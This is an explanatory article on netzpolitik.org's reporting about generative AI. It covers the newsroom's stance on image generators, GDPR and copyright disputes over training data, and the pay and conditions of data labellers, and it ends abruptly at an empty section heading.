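# netzpolitik.org's reporting on generative AI, ChatGPT and training data

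## The outlet and how its newsroom approached generative AI

netzpolitik.org is a German-language news site about digital rights. It covers surveillance, data protection, net neutrality and open-source software, along with the laws that bear on them. Markus Beckedahl founded it as a blog in 2002 and led it until July 2022. Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang have shared the post of editor-in-chief since August of that year. The founder, who also helped to start the internet conference re:publica, set up a separate centre for digital rights and democracy in 2025, according to the biographical note with Beckedahl's *Jenseits der Plattformlogik*.

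In 2015 the site's reporting led to a treason investigation. Staff had published internal documents about plans by Germany's domestic intelligence service to expand its surveillance of social networks. On 31 July they announced that the federal public prosecutor was investigating Beckedahl, the reporter Andre Meister and an unknown source. Four days later the justice minister, Heiko Maas, forced the prosecutor, Harald Range, into retirement. Publishing documents that governments want to keep private is still a large part of the newsroom's work.

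A non-profit association owns the site. Its founding meeting adopted the statutes in April 2013. Under the current version, *Satzung netzpolitik.org e. V* (2026), the association exists to promote public education and consumer protection, above all in online privacy, digital consumer rights and media literacy. Only individuals, not companies, can join. The members elect a supervisory board, which appoints two full-time directors: one from the chief editors and one from the management.

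Nearly all of netzpolitik.org's income comes from reader donations. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in 228,638 euros, of which 218,843 were donations, including 15,000 from a single donor, according to its quarterly accounts, *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026). It spent 297,053 euros, 232,571 of them on staff, which left a shortfall of about 68,000 euros for the quarter, although donations for the year to date were 222 euros ahead of plan. The outlet is small. In the weekly review *Die Woche, in der Sachsen ihren Landtag zur Vernunft riefen*, Schwarzbeck (2026) counted 11 new texts for that week in June.

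On the donation page, *Spenden* (2023), the staff write that they report factually but take a stance and do not claim to be neutral. The site has no advertising or paywall, though it accepts donations from companies. The lack of advertising removes an obvious conflict of interest in covering AI, since no AI company buys space next to the articles. Relying on donations may create a milder one, because donors are mostly people who already worry about surveillance and corporate power and would be less receptive to an article on why they should worry less.

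### Who is speaking

How much we can infer about the newsroom from an article depends on the article's label. Ordinary news reports have none. In one such report, *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training* (2026), staff writer Dachwitz covers a warning by the privacy organisation noyb about the use of Europeans' data to train AI. The headline puts "digital expropriation" in quotation marks, as someone else's words. But the introduction states without attribution that the change would mainly help American corporations, so the stance is visible in the news pages too.

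Staff opinion pieces usually have the words "Ein Kommentar" or "Ein Essay" at the end of the introduction. Guest contributions carry the byline "Gastbeitrag". A text can be both, like Spielkamp's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* (2026), which gives an outsider's opinion that the editors chose to publish. Columns have fixed names and individual authors. "Degitalisierung" has discussed inflated expectations of AI several times. "Breakpoint" covers a wider range of topics, and Siepmann's *Aufruf zu digitalem Ungehorsam* (2026), published in that column, argues that surveillance makes people obedient even when nobody is watching. "Trugbild" ("illusion"), by Vincent Först, covers culture and online media. In interviews, the claims are the interviewee's, though the editors choose whom to interview.

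The podcast has two formats: "On The Record", in which the hosts talk to outside guests, and "Off The Record", in which the staff talk about their own work. One "Off The Record" episode, introduced by Köver (2026) in *Und lustig sind sie auch noch*, featured a colleague who had just taken over the IT department and another who had spent three months in the newsroom. The staff also used "Off The Record" for their first public discussion of what to do about generative AI.

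### How a generative model learns

Most of the disputes in the coverage stem from how companies build these systems. Developers need an enormous amount of material and get most of it by scraping, the automated copying of websites. Much of that material is under copyright. In *Stellungnahme*, a statement for the German parliament's culture committee, the law professor Katharina de la Durantaye (2026) wrote that training generative AI requires very many protected works, and that their owners fear the resulting products will replace them.

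To train a language model, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then computes an error, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection. Image generators learn from pictures paired with descriptions. In the common "diffusion" design, the program adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to remove it, using the description as a guide. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture.

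People write or check descriptions and filter out violent or illegal material. Once a language model can continue a text, they write sample answers and rank the model's own, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Much of this is low-paid contract work.

### Nuns with beer, and the word "KI"

Episode 263 of "Off The Record", on generative AI, appeared in early 2023 under the title "Das nächste große Ding" ("the next big thing"). The staff admitted that image generators such as Stable Diffusion had astonished them too. They asked how to approach a new subject, how to report on it without celebrating or demonising the technology, and whether it is acceptable to say "KI", the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence, at all. The accompanying picture showed nuns drinking beer, with a caption explaining that historical images of this are hard to find but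 easy to generate.

*Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a text on generative AI between art and artifice, offers one argument for avoiding the word "intelligence". It describes the systems as classifying by statistical probability. On that account, even verbs such as "recognise" and "interpret" mislead, because nobody is doing the recognising. Readers who imagine an intelligent being also tend to overlook the company that runs the system and the people whose work went into it.

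netzpolitik.org never settled on a usage, to judge by its headlines and introductions. In 2025 and 2026 "sogenannte Künstliche Intelligenz" (so-called artificial intelligence) and "KI" in quotation marks appear alongside plain "KI", sometimes in articles a few days apart. The quotation marks probably achieve little. They tell the reader that the writer has doubts, without saying what the software does. "Language model" or "image generator" is more use, and the newsroom often writes that too.

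The staff also used the tools. Several articles in early 2023 carried generated pictures, at least two of them made with DiffusionBee, a free program that runs Stable Diffusion on the user's own computer. One of these two illustrated a column about a planned "robot lawyer" in an American court, and its caption described the picture as the way an AI imagines an AI lawyer. A picture of a killer robot, in a report on a summit about military AI, had a similar caption. Although the newsroom was wondering whether it could say "KI", these captions overstated what the software does, since it does not imagine anything when it turns noise into a picture. The other DiffusionBee picture formed the background to an interview with the researcher Milagros Miceli about the workers behind AI. Its caption named the generator and added that legions of workers stand behind such models, which made the picture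 an example of the article's subject.

### "Hands off image generators"

Three years later, in January 2026, the site published an essay with much firmer advice. "Generative KI: Finger weg von Bildgeneratoren" ("Hands off image generators") told newsrooms not to use image generators. Its reasons included high invisible costs and the dangerous concentration of power in the big technology companies. The argument did not depend on the pictures being ugly, and the author granted that some are better than "slop", the usual word for mass-produced AI filler.

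The caption refers to visible pixels and invisible computing operations. Someone who orders a picture sees the result and perhaps a small fee, but not the computation behind it or the electricity this takes. The argument's weakness is that it also applies to language models and automatic transcription, which run on the same kind of hardware. A newsroom that gave up image generators for this reason alone would have to explain why it kept the other tools. It could fairly answer that an illustration is usually dispensable, and that an editor who needs something above a text on data protection can take a photograph from an archive.

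The argument about power does not depend on how much electricity it takes to generate a picture. Each newsroom that routinely uses an image generator becomes another dependent customer in a market with few sellers. The Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag, which assesses new technology for the German parliament, also lists a future concentration of creative AI services in a few firms among the possible risks under discussion, along with a loss of esteem for creative work. The argument applies much more strongly to a subscription to a large company's service than to a free program like DiffusionBee, where picture requests never leave the user's computer.

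A more common objection concerns the source material. The ethicist Kirchschlaeger (2025) argued in *Ethical Pictures in the Age of "AI"* that AI images exploit existing data in violation of privacy and copyright, and that people should rely on photographs taken by humans until someone resolves these problems. If a company trained a generator only on licensed pictures, much of his argument would no longer apply, but the essay's two reasons still would.

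Deception came up on the site within days of the essay, when netzpolitik.org reported that the Saxon branch of a police union had illustrated a press release with a generated picture of a bleeding officer. The union defended the picture as a "symbolic illustration" and pointed to privacy rights and a continuing investigation. netzpolitik.org showed it only in pixelated form, which seems right, because readers could see what kind of image was at issue without the site circulating another unpixelated copy.

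In *Visuelle Fake-News*, Kräher (2026) reported in August that Upday, an Axel Springer news portal that generates its articles with AI, had illustrated many of them with misleading AI pictures. After an inquiry from the media-criticism site Übermedien, a spokesperson announced that Upday would stop using such pictures, and staff began removing the old ones but left the automated texts up.

### Först and the question of quality

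The German debate about AI in newspapers in the summer of 2026 was mostly about writing. Niewendick (2026), in *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus*, treated the case of the Berlin daily Tagesspiegel as the start of a debate and warned that texts secretly written by AI endanger trust in journalism. A month later, Först (2026) took the opposing position in *Eine Frage der Qualität*, part of his "Trugbild" column.

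Först begins with the embarrassment around using AI. An elderly journalist had outraged colleagues by generating whole articles, and participants in a writing workshop had confessed, some in tears, to using AI for an exercise. Först's friends in the arts disdain it too, but when he asks, most of them say they work with chatbots, including a musician looking for inspiration, an author, and a founder who uses them for spreadsheets. So for him the question is no longer "Why AI?" but "How AI?", and he thinks what matters is a work's quality and force, together with its economic use to whoever made it.

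Först partly accepts the main objection to his position, that a chatbot's output is theft because it comes from other people's work. He then compares two songs that sample Kraftwerk. New Order assembled "Blue Monday" from snippets of Kraftwerk and other musicians, and he thinks the band's idea and skill in arranging them made something new and greater than its parts. The producer Moses Pelham looped two seconds of Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" under the rap song "Nur mir", where Först finds the sample arbitrary and replaceable. Kraftwerk sued, and the two sides have been in court since 1999. Först leaves the legal question aside, but he thinks only New Order had a reason to borrow from Kraftwerk.

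The comparison with sampling works as a defence of borrowing in general, but it fits generative AI less well. A producer who samples knows which record they are using, while someone who prompts a generator usually doesn't know whose work shaped the result and so can't credit or pay them.

Först also holds that an AI cannot go beyond the sum of its data on its own, and that this last step takes a user with ideas. He offers no evidence for this, and his examples could not provide any, since a person is in charge in each of them. His argument depends only on the same tools yielding very different work, which he illustrates well by contrasting the artist Jon Rafman with "Danny Bones", an invented far-right musician whose makers use him to spread political slogans. Först concludes that the values of producers and audiences make the difference, and that people need taste and media literacy to tell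 the results apart.

None of this answers the January essay, which had already granted that some generated pictures are good. An image can easily pass Först's test even if making it did the harm the essay objects to. Quality is also an odd test for a newsroom, since the police union's picture of a bleeding officer was a problem precisely because it was effective.

### Is there a rule?

Other German newsrooms have begun to write down their positions on AI. In June, *KI und Journalismus* (Junge, 2026) set out how the Berlin daily taz wants to handle AI, at a time when readers find it increasingly hard to tell human writing from machine writing. But in October, *Grenzen der KI im Journalismus* (Menschen Machen Medien, 2026), an article in the media magazine of the trade union ver.di, reported that more and more publishers use AI without binding rules.

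netzpolitik.org appears not to have published a rule of its own. The January essay and Först's column are both signed opinions, and neither binds the staff. The picture credits do lean towards the essay. Seven articles and podcast episodes from June to October 2026 carried paintings by Monet and Bosch, an agency picture, a snapshot from the podcast studio and images from a free photo library, and none credited an AI generator. The nearest thing was the fractal above Schwarzbeck's weekly review, which the caption credited to MandelBrowser and its developer, Tomasz Śmigielski. A fractal program computes its pictures from a formula and needs nobody else's images to do it.

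## Training data: privacy and copyright

Suppose a hobby blogger in Kassel writes a post about a street festival and its organiser, a teacher called Anna Weber. He gives her date of birth and praises her six years of work on the festival. A company scrapes the post, and it ends up in a language model's training data. Weber might object under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, because the post is about her, and the blogger might object under copyright law because he wrote it. Neither can waive the other's rights, so a company that pays the blogger for his text must still respect Weber's data protection rights.

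### What a company needs before it uses her data

The GDPR applies to information about an identifiable person even if it is already public. It also applies to AI. *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025), from LfDI Baden-Württemberg, the German state's data protection authority, starts from the rule that the regulation covers any AI application that processes personal data. The company therefore needs one of six legal grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interest. Weber has no contract with the company, and nobody who scrapes billions of pages can realistically ask everyone named on them for consent. That leaves legitimate interest, the ground AI companies mostly rely on.

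A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a three-step test. First, it has to name a real and lawful interest, such as building a chatbot to sell. Second, it has to need the data for that purpose, so if the model would learn just as well from the post without Weber's date of birth, the company should remove the date. Third, it has to weigh its interest against hers, considering how sensitive the data is, what harm could come to her and whether she could reasonably have expected the use. Someone who runs a street festival expects the neighbours to read about it, but probably doesn't expect a chatbot to answer strangers' questions about her. Safeguards such as filtering and an easy opt-out count in the company's favour. If the blogger had mentioned that Weber had an illness, the balancing test alone would not be enough, because health data needs a further justification.

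Once the company has Weber's data, she also has the right to ask what it holds about her, demand that it correct errors, and object to the processing. These rights work well for a customer database, where a clerk can find her row and change it, but a language model has no such row. Training on the post makes small changes across billions of the model's internal numbers, and a model asked for her birthday will produce a plausible date whether or not it has seen the right one. The company can correct its copy of the blog post, but that doesn't change a model it has already trained. It can also block answers about Weber, but that blocks the true ones too.

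### ChatGPT and the regulators

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 it ordered a provisional stop to OpenAI's processing of Italian data, and OpenAI took the service offline in Italy. Twelve days later, the authority's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the terms for lifting the order. OpenAI could no longer cite its contract with users as the ground for training on their data and had to choose between consent and legitimate interest. It had to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to training. It also had to correct false statements about them or, where that was technically impossible, erase their data. The authority also demanded a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online to tell Italians that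 OpenAI had probably collected their data.

ChatGPT came back at the end of April. In December 2024 the authority announced a fine of 15 million euros, partly because OpenAI had trained on personal data without first choosing a legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The authority did not decide whether legitimate interest would have been a sufficient basis. That question went to Ireland, where OpenAI had since set up its European headquarters.

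noyb, the Austrian organisation led by the lawyer Max Schrems, went after the errors instead. In April 2024 it filed a complaint for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date, only block information about the person. The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, is a record of slow procedure. The Austrian authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. In June OpenAI replied to the request for access, incompletely in noyb's view. By September the Austrians had concluded that the case was not theirs alone, and in January 2025 the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit. It was still pending about 19 months after filing, all over a birthday.

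In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway because ChatGPT had told a man with no criminal record that he had murdered two of his children, mixing in true details such as his home town. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and it no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data could still be inside the model. It also argued that a small notice about possible mistakes does not excuse a company from the GDPR's duty of accuracy.

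Even if noyb won both cases, Weber would not know whether the company was allowed to use the blog post. The cases are about false statements, such as an invented murder, which a model could produce even if everyone described in its training texts had consented.

### Can anyone weigh what they cannot see?

Law professor Paulina Jo Pesch addressed the question of legality in a 2025 guest article for netzpolitik.org, "Schluss mit der Zögerlichkeit" ("No more hesitancy"). As Ingo Dachwitz summarises her argument in *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training*, the balancing test cannot simply favour the companies, because nobody involved knows exactly what happens to people's data inside an AI system or where it will turn up again. In Weber's case, the company would have to weigh its interest against a risk to her that it cannot describe.

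Some of this opacity is deliberate. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out of the technical report how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Fortune (2023) collected the reactions, including a suggestion that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". netzpolitik.org used the same joke in a headline that year, "OpenAI ist jetzt ClosedAI" ("OpenAI is now ClosedAI"). Pesch's argument is strongest here, because the GDPR requires the company to show compliance, and a regulator can hardly check a balancing exercise over data that the company won't identify.

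The rest of the opacity is technical, and here her argument may be too broad. Even a developer who published every source could not say exactly what the model had retained about Weber. If that were enough to fail the test, nobody, including universities and public broadcasters, could train a large model on personal data without consent. Pesch could accept this consequence, but European regulators have not. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in an opinion that legitimate interest can justify AI training, depending on the facts of each case. Dachwitz acknowledges this but adds that lawyers dispute whether the balance of interests would always favour the companies.

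In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted legitimate interest as the legal ground, but only in fast-track proceedings, which allow a less thorough examination. Meta had announced its plans and let users object beforehand. Weber is in a worse position than those users because nobody told her about the scraper, so she could not opt out.

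### The Data Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling the matter through the Data Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. A new Article 88c would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission's stated aim was to make Europe more competitive without weakening protection.

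Cyprus, which chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate, in the first half of 2026, removed the clause. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported this in April under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council took a stricter position than the EU's own data protection bodies, which had backed the clause in February on condition that lawmakers added safeguards, according to Agence Europe. Ireland then took over the chair and put the clause back in a draft of 3 September, now numbered 88bis.

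Dachwitz reported on the leaked draft on 21 September. He wrote that Germany and other large member states had pushed for the clause because it could help European AI companies. Schrems said publicly that the main winners would instead be large corporations that already hold enormous collections of data, and that the plan amounted to the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. He also warned that the clause covered any kind of AI for any purpose, even disinformation or killer drones.

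The argument about drones is the weaker part, because a legal ground for using data does not legalise whatever a company builds with it, and other laws on weapons and manipulation would still apply. His point about who benefits is better. The clause would give everyone the same permission, but a company with twenty years of chats and photos has far more data to use than a start-up in Darmstadt. Still, the German government has a case. Large companies already train on the basis of legitimate interest and can afford to defend themselves in court, while a small firm may drop a project because its lawyer cannot promise that it is legal. Legal certainty would help the small firm more, but the firm would still lack data and computing power.

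According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German information site about AI, the Council's text allows processing on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6 of the GDPR, and so without consent. Article 6 includes a balancing test, which on a cautious reading would still apply. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published after the Council's vote, reads the clause as an automatic presumption that the company's interest wins, even over people who have never been its customers. The cautious reading seems closer to the reported wording, and "expropriation" is too strong for a rule that leaves Weber a right to object. But the rule would give companies statutory support in every dispute.

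The right to object is also weaker than the unconditional one the Commission had proposed. The Council refers instead to Article 21 of the GDPR, which lets people object for reasons arising from their particular situation and lets the company refuse if it has compelling grounds. noyb points out that this right would apply even without the reference.

The member states argued about the clause until the end. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported for netzpolitik.org that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in a law that had so far named none. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes to the rules, and Germany delayed a vote so that it could propose exempting certain companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR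 altogether.

On 21 October the Council agreed its position, which included the AI clause. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the position kept high standards for privacy, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). noyb wrote that the Council had approved the clause with German support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported for netzpolitik.org that Germany had voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia. Both accounts can be true, because Germany had lobbied for the clause and the objections that Rudl lists concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

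None of this is law yet. The European Parliament plans to adopt its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. The Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand rules out compromises on data protection. Ströbele Romero quotes the conservative Aura Salla as wanting "a real deregulation agenda". Salla thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. The two had more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

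Other parts of the package besides the AI clause also matter to someone in Weber's position. netzpolitik.org's article collection *Digitaler Omnibus* includes a November report by Muna Turki on a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that the proposal will weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have requested access to their data to defend their rights at work.

### The blogger's side

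Copyright normally gives the blogger control over copies of his post, and a scraper makes copies. But in 2019 the EU created an exception for text and data mining, which Germany wrote into its Copyright Act as section 44b. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and correlations. Anyone, including companies, may copy works for this purpose without paying the author.

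The person copying must have lawful access to the work and must delete the copies once they are no longer needed for the analysis. Authors can also reserve their rights, but for online works German law requires them to do so in machine-readable form. A blogger who wants to opt out therefore needs something like a file on his site with instructions for scrapers. Research organisations have a separate exception, which authors cannot opt out of.

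The central question is whether training counts as text and data mining. Training extracts statistical patterns from text, which is close to the wording of the definition. Many authors respond that lawmakers in 2019 had research and analysis in mind, not systems whose output competes with the works they were trained on.

The photographer Robert Kneschke brought the first big German case, against LAION, a Hamburg association that had compiled a public list of links to almost six billion images, with descriptions. LAION had downloaded the images to check that they matched their descriptions. One of them was a photo of his on the website of a picture agency whose terms of use prohibited automated programs. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024, relying on the exception for research. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal and held that the general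 exception applied as well. It found that the prohibition in the terms of use had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Kneschke's case was about assembling a dataset before training. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the trained model. Given simple prompts, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the model itself, that this was a reproduction in the legal sense, and that the mining exception covers copies made for analysis but not works that a model has memorised. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was not yet final.

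The two courts' rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. A company may copy the blogger's post about a street festival to analyse it, but the exception no longer protects the company if its model can later reproduce the post. A model easily memorises a famous song because it appears on thousands of pages. The festival post probably appears only once, so a model is less likely to memorise it, and the Munich ruling would do little to help the blogger.

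### Luxembourg and the chatbot that looks things up

C-250/25 is the first case on generative AI before the Court of Justice of the EU. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, sued Google over the use of its articles in the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court, summarises it. He thinks the Court should decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles. He still answers them, concluding that the mining exception, as a rule, permits training language models on protected works.

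This is good news for AI companies, with limits. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. Szpunar (2026) warns in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled, though KIberblick notes that they often follow such advice.

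Szpunar is stricter about what Gemini does after training. When a user asks about the news, the chatbot fetches articles from the web and writes an answer from them. He would let it report the facts, since nobody owns them. He sees a possible infringement if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if the answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, the provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has taken no credible steps against them. This could matter more to publishers than the training question, because they lose a reader immediately when an answer replaces an article.

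The competition lawyer Thibault Schrepel doubts that publishers would benefit much from such a right. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. His objection also applies to training, because a right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that depends on the same company for its visitors.

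### What netzpolitik.org's licence does

netzpolitik.org publishes its own texts under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA. Anyone may copy and adapt them if they credit the source, do not use them commercially and put adaptations under the same terms. Pictures can have stricter terms, like the agency graphic above Rudl's report, which is marked "all rights reserved".

The ban on commercial use probably doesn't prevent OpenAI or Google from training on the articles. A Creative Commons licence grants permission where copyright would otherwise require it, and its text leaves legal exceptions untouched. If the mining exception covers training, the companies need no licence and can ignore its conditions. Creative Commons has said that its licences do not amount to a reservation of rights against mining.

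The licence still matters where the exception doesn't apply. A commercial site that republishes a full article breaches the licence, and on the Munich court's reasoning, a company whose chatbot reproduces one might too. To keep its articles out of training, netzpolitik.org would need a machine-readable reservation, and even that would cover only its own site. The licence allows others to repost the articles, and scrapers can collect those copies. The licence also doesn't affect the GDPR claims of people named in the articles.

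## The people who label the data

Data workers collect, label, check or moderate the data that AI systems and platforms depend on. A labeller attaches descriptions to raw data, for instance by drawing a box around every cyclist in a street scene or marking which photos contain a cat. The material can be disturbing. Rojas (2025) reported for the news agency AFP, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, that people have to sort and annotate thousands of crime scene images before a system can learn to write an autopsy report.

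Other data workers check what a model produces. They write and rank answers, or try to provoke the model into a dangerous reply. Content moderators decide whether a post may stay on a platform. Their decisions mainly protect users, but companies also use them to train automatic filters, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026). The jobs overlap in practice. In the paper's survey, 18 of the 78 moderators also labelled data.

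### From the AI company to the worker

An AI company that needs a million labelled images rarely hires the labellers itself. It writes instructions, sets a price and a deadline, and gives the job to a contractor. Some contractors are outsourcing firms like Sama, which hire people and supervise them, often in an office. Others are platforms like Scale AI's Remotasks, where self-employed people pick up tasks online. Contractors can also recruit through other firms. GlobalLogic gets some of its workers through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity.

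In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 such contractors between them. She had to piece this together from public sources, so the real number is probably higher.

Platforms usually pay by the task, and only if the client accepts the result. If the client rejects work because the instructions were unclear, the worker isn't paid. Non-disclosure agreements stop workers from discussing their work with each other or telling a future employer what they did. Workers who don't know who the client is can't complain to it, and the client can say that someone else is their employer.

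The contractor often has little power too. American data workers who trained Google's AI for the contractor Appen won a raise from 10 to 14.50 dollars an hour. A year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Google told the Guardian that it wanted more efficiency. The raise may have had nothing to do with the decision, but other contractors considering a raise will have noticed that Appen lost the contract after granting one.

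Piece pay also hides unpaid time. A hypothetical worker who earns 10 cents per image and labels one a minute makes 6 dollars an hour on paper. If she sits at her computer for eight hours but the platform has no tasks for two of them, she labels 360 images, worth 36 dollars. The client rejects a tenth and pays nothing for those, which leaves 32.40 dollars. That is 4.05 dollars for each of the eight hours, about a third less than the rate on paper.

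Waiting like this is common, at least in the United States. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks and a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30 percent were paid for that time. Median pay was 15 dollars an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Someone with that pay and those hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would average about 11.76 dollars an hour.

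### Miceli, Kinyua and the Bundestag

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, netzpolitik.org interviewed Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist who leads a team at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute. The interview is in the site's collection *Künstliche Intelligenz*. In their introduction, the editors said that people toil behind ChatGPT for a handful of dollars and that tech companies like to hide this.

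Ingo Dachwitz interviewed her again in 2024, when she and others launched the Data Workers' Inquiry. The project was inspired by a questionnaire Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, but here the workers do the research. Each "community researcher" chooses a question, interviews colleagues and picks a format, while the academics advise on method and legal risks. The results include podcasts, documentaries, comics and a zine about African women who moderated content for Sama in Kenya.

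In *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, Dachwitz reports that Miceli put hourly wages as low as 2 dollars in Kenya and 1.70 dollars in Argentina. Miceli had met workers who didn't consult a lawyer or a psychologist because they had been told it would break their non-disclosure agreement. She also described Syrian refugees who labelled satellite images for surveillance drones and suspected that the images showed the region they had fled.

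In a German example, Miceli said that a content moderator at Telus International in Essen had suffered retaliation for testifying to the Bundestag, and she spoke of lost income. The hearing was probably that of 14 June 2023, when the digital committee had two moderators as guests, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 40. Sitzung* (2023). The interview includes no reply from Telus.

Dachwitz later wrote the book *Digitaler Kolonialismus* ("digital colonialism") with Sven Hilbig. Its introduction, *Des Kolonialismus neue Kleider* ("colonialism's new clothes"), describes asking ChatGPT whom we have to thank for the digital revolution. ChatGPT lists European and American men, including Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. Such success stories omit outsourced workers, among others.

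The colonial comparison is partly right. French companies send data work to Madagascar, a former colony, and the research project Fairwork found that platform workers in poorer countries have worse conditions even when they do the same tasks for the same client. But six of the 17 firms that Pidoux and colleagues mapped have their headquarters in Africa, and the American survey shows that data work is also insecure and badly paid in the US, where most of the big clients are based. A quarter of the survey's respondents relied on public assistance.

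netzpolitik.org also interviewed Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. According to the introduction in the site's collection *Data Labelers Association*, she explained why she doesn't count on trade unions and why German carmakers share the responsibility. Her own work had included labelling data for self-driving cars. Her co-founder Ephantus Kanyugi told Arets, in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, that the founders had wanted a union, but this proved difficult in Kenya, so they set up an association in early 2025. It had 800 members within a few months.

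Kinyua started labelling in 2017. In BMZ Digital.Global's *5 Questions for…Joan Kinyua*, she recalls that workers had to reach 95 percent accuracy every day, and that those who scored 94 lost their bonus and their Saturday. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she says she prefers to name and shame the client, because companies like Meta dispute that Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over them. This can work against a famous brand, but it is less useful to labellers who don't know who the client is, which Kinyua says is the first thing she would change.

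On 15 April 2026 she spoke at an expert discussion in the Bundestag's digital committee. netzpolitik.org reported the same day that the experts had called on Germany to take more responsibility. Zerr, Meiser and colleagues (2026), members of the opposition party Die Linke, give a fuller account in *Arbeitsbedingungen und psychischer Gesundheitsschutz von Datenarbeiterinnen und Datenarbeitern*, a list of 28 questions to the government. According to their summary, Kinyua said she had worked for eight years, often without a contract or health insurance, for about 30,000 shillings (250 dollars) a month. She had to look at surveillance footage and scenes of violence, and developed panic attacks. Julia Kloiber of the German organisation SUPERRR Lab added that the job is often a dead end, because people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement can't prove what they have done.

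One demand at the discussion was that Germany recognise data work as an occupation with formal training. Kenyan and German data workers meeting in Nairobi in August 2024 had also asked for professional recognition, one of eight joint demands in SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. They also wanted round-the-clock access to independent therapists, contracts directly with the client, and an end to the non-disclosure agreements. A German training certificate might help a moderator in Essen find the next job, but it would do little for a labeller in Nairobi. It matters much more to her whether German and EU supply chain laws cover digital services such as data work, which Zerr and colleagues also asked the government.

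Recognition also won't help workers much if they lose their jobs. In 2025 TikTok dismissed about 150 people from its moderation department in Berlin and gave their work to outside contractors and an AI that the dismissed workers had helped train.

During the men's World Cup in summer 2026, netzpolitik.org reported on data work in football, under a headline about invisible workers who "steer" the game. Annotators in countries such as the Philippines, Cambodia and Brazil log up to 3,000 actions per match, including tackles, goals and red cards, as Heath describes in the magazine Geographical. Match data then feeds products like Football AI Pro, which FIFA launched with Lenovo and which generates tactical reports for the teams, according to Tech Policy Press. Coaches still decide how to use the reports, so "steer" slightly overstates the workers' role. But the example is a good one, because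 most viewers would assume that cameras and sensors collect all the match data.

### The 435 million

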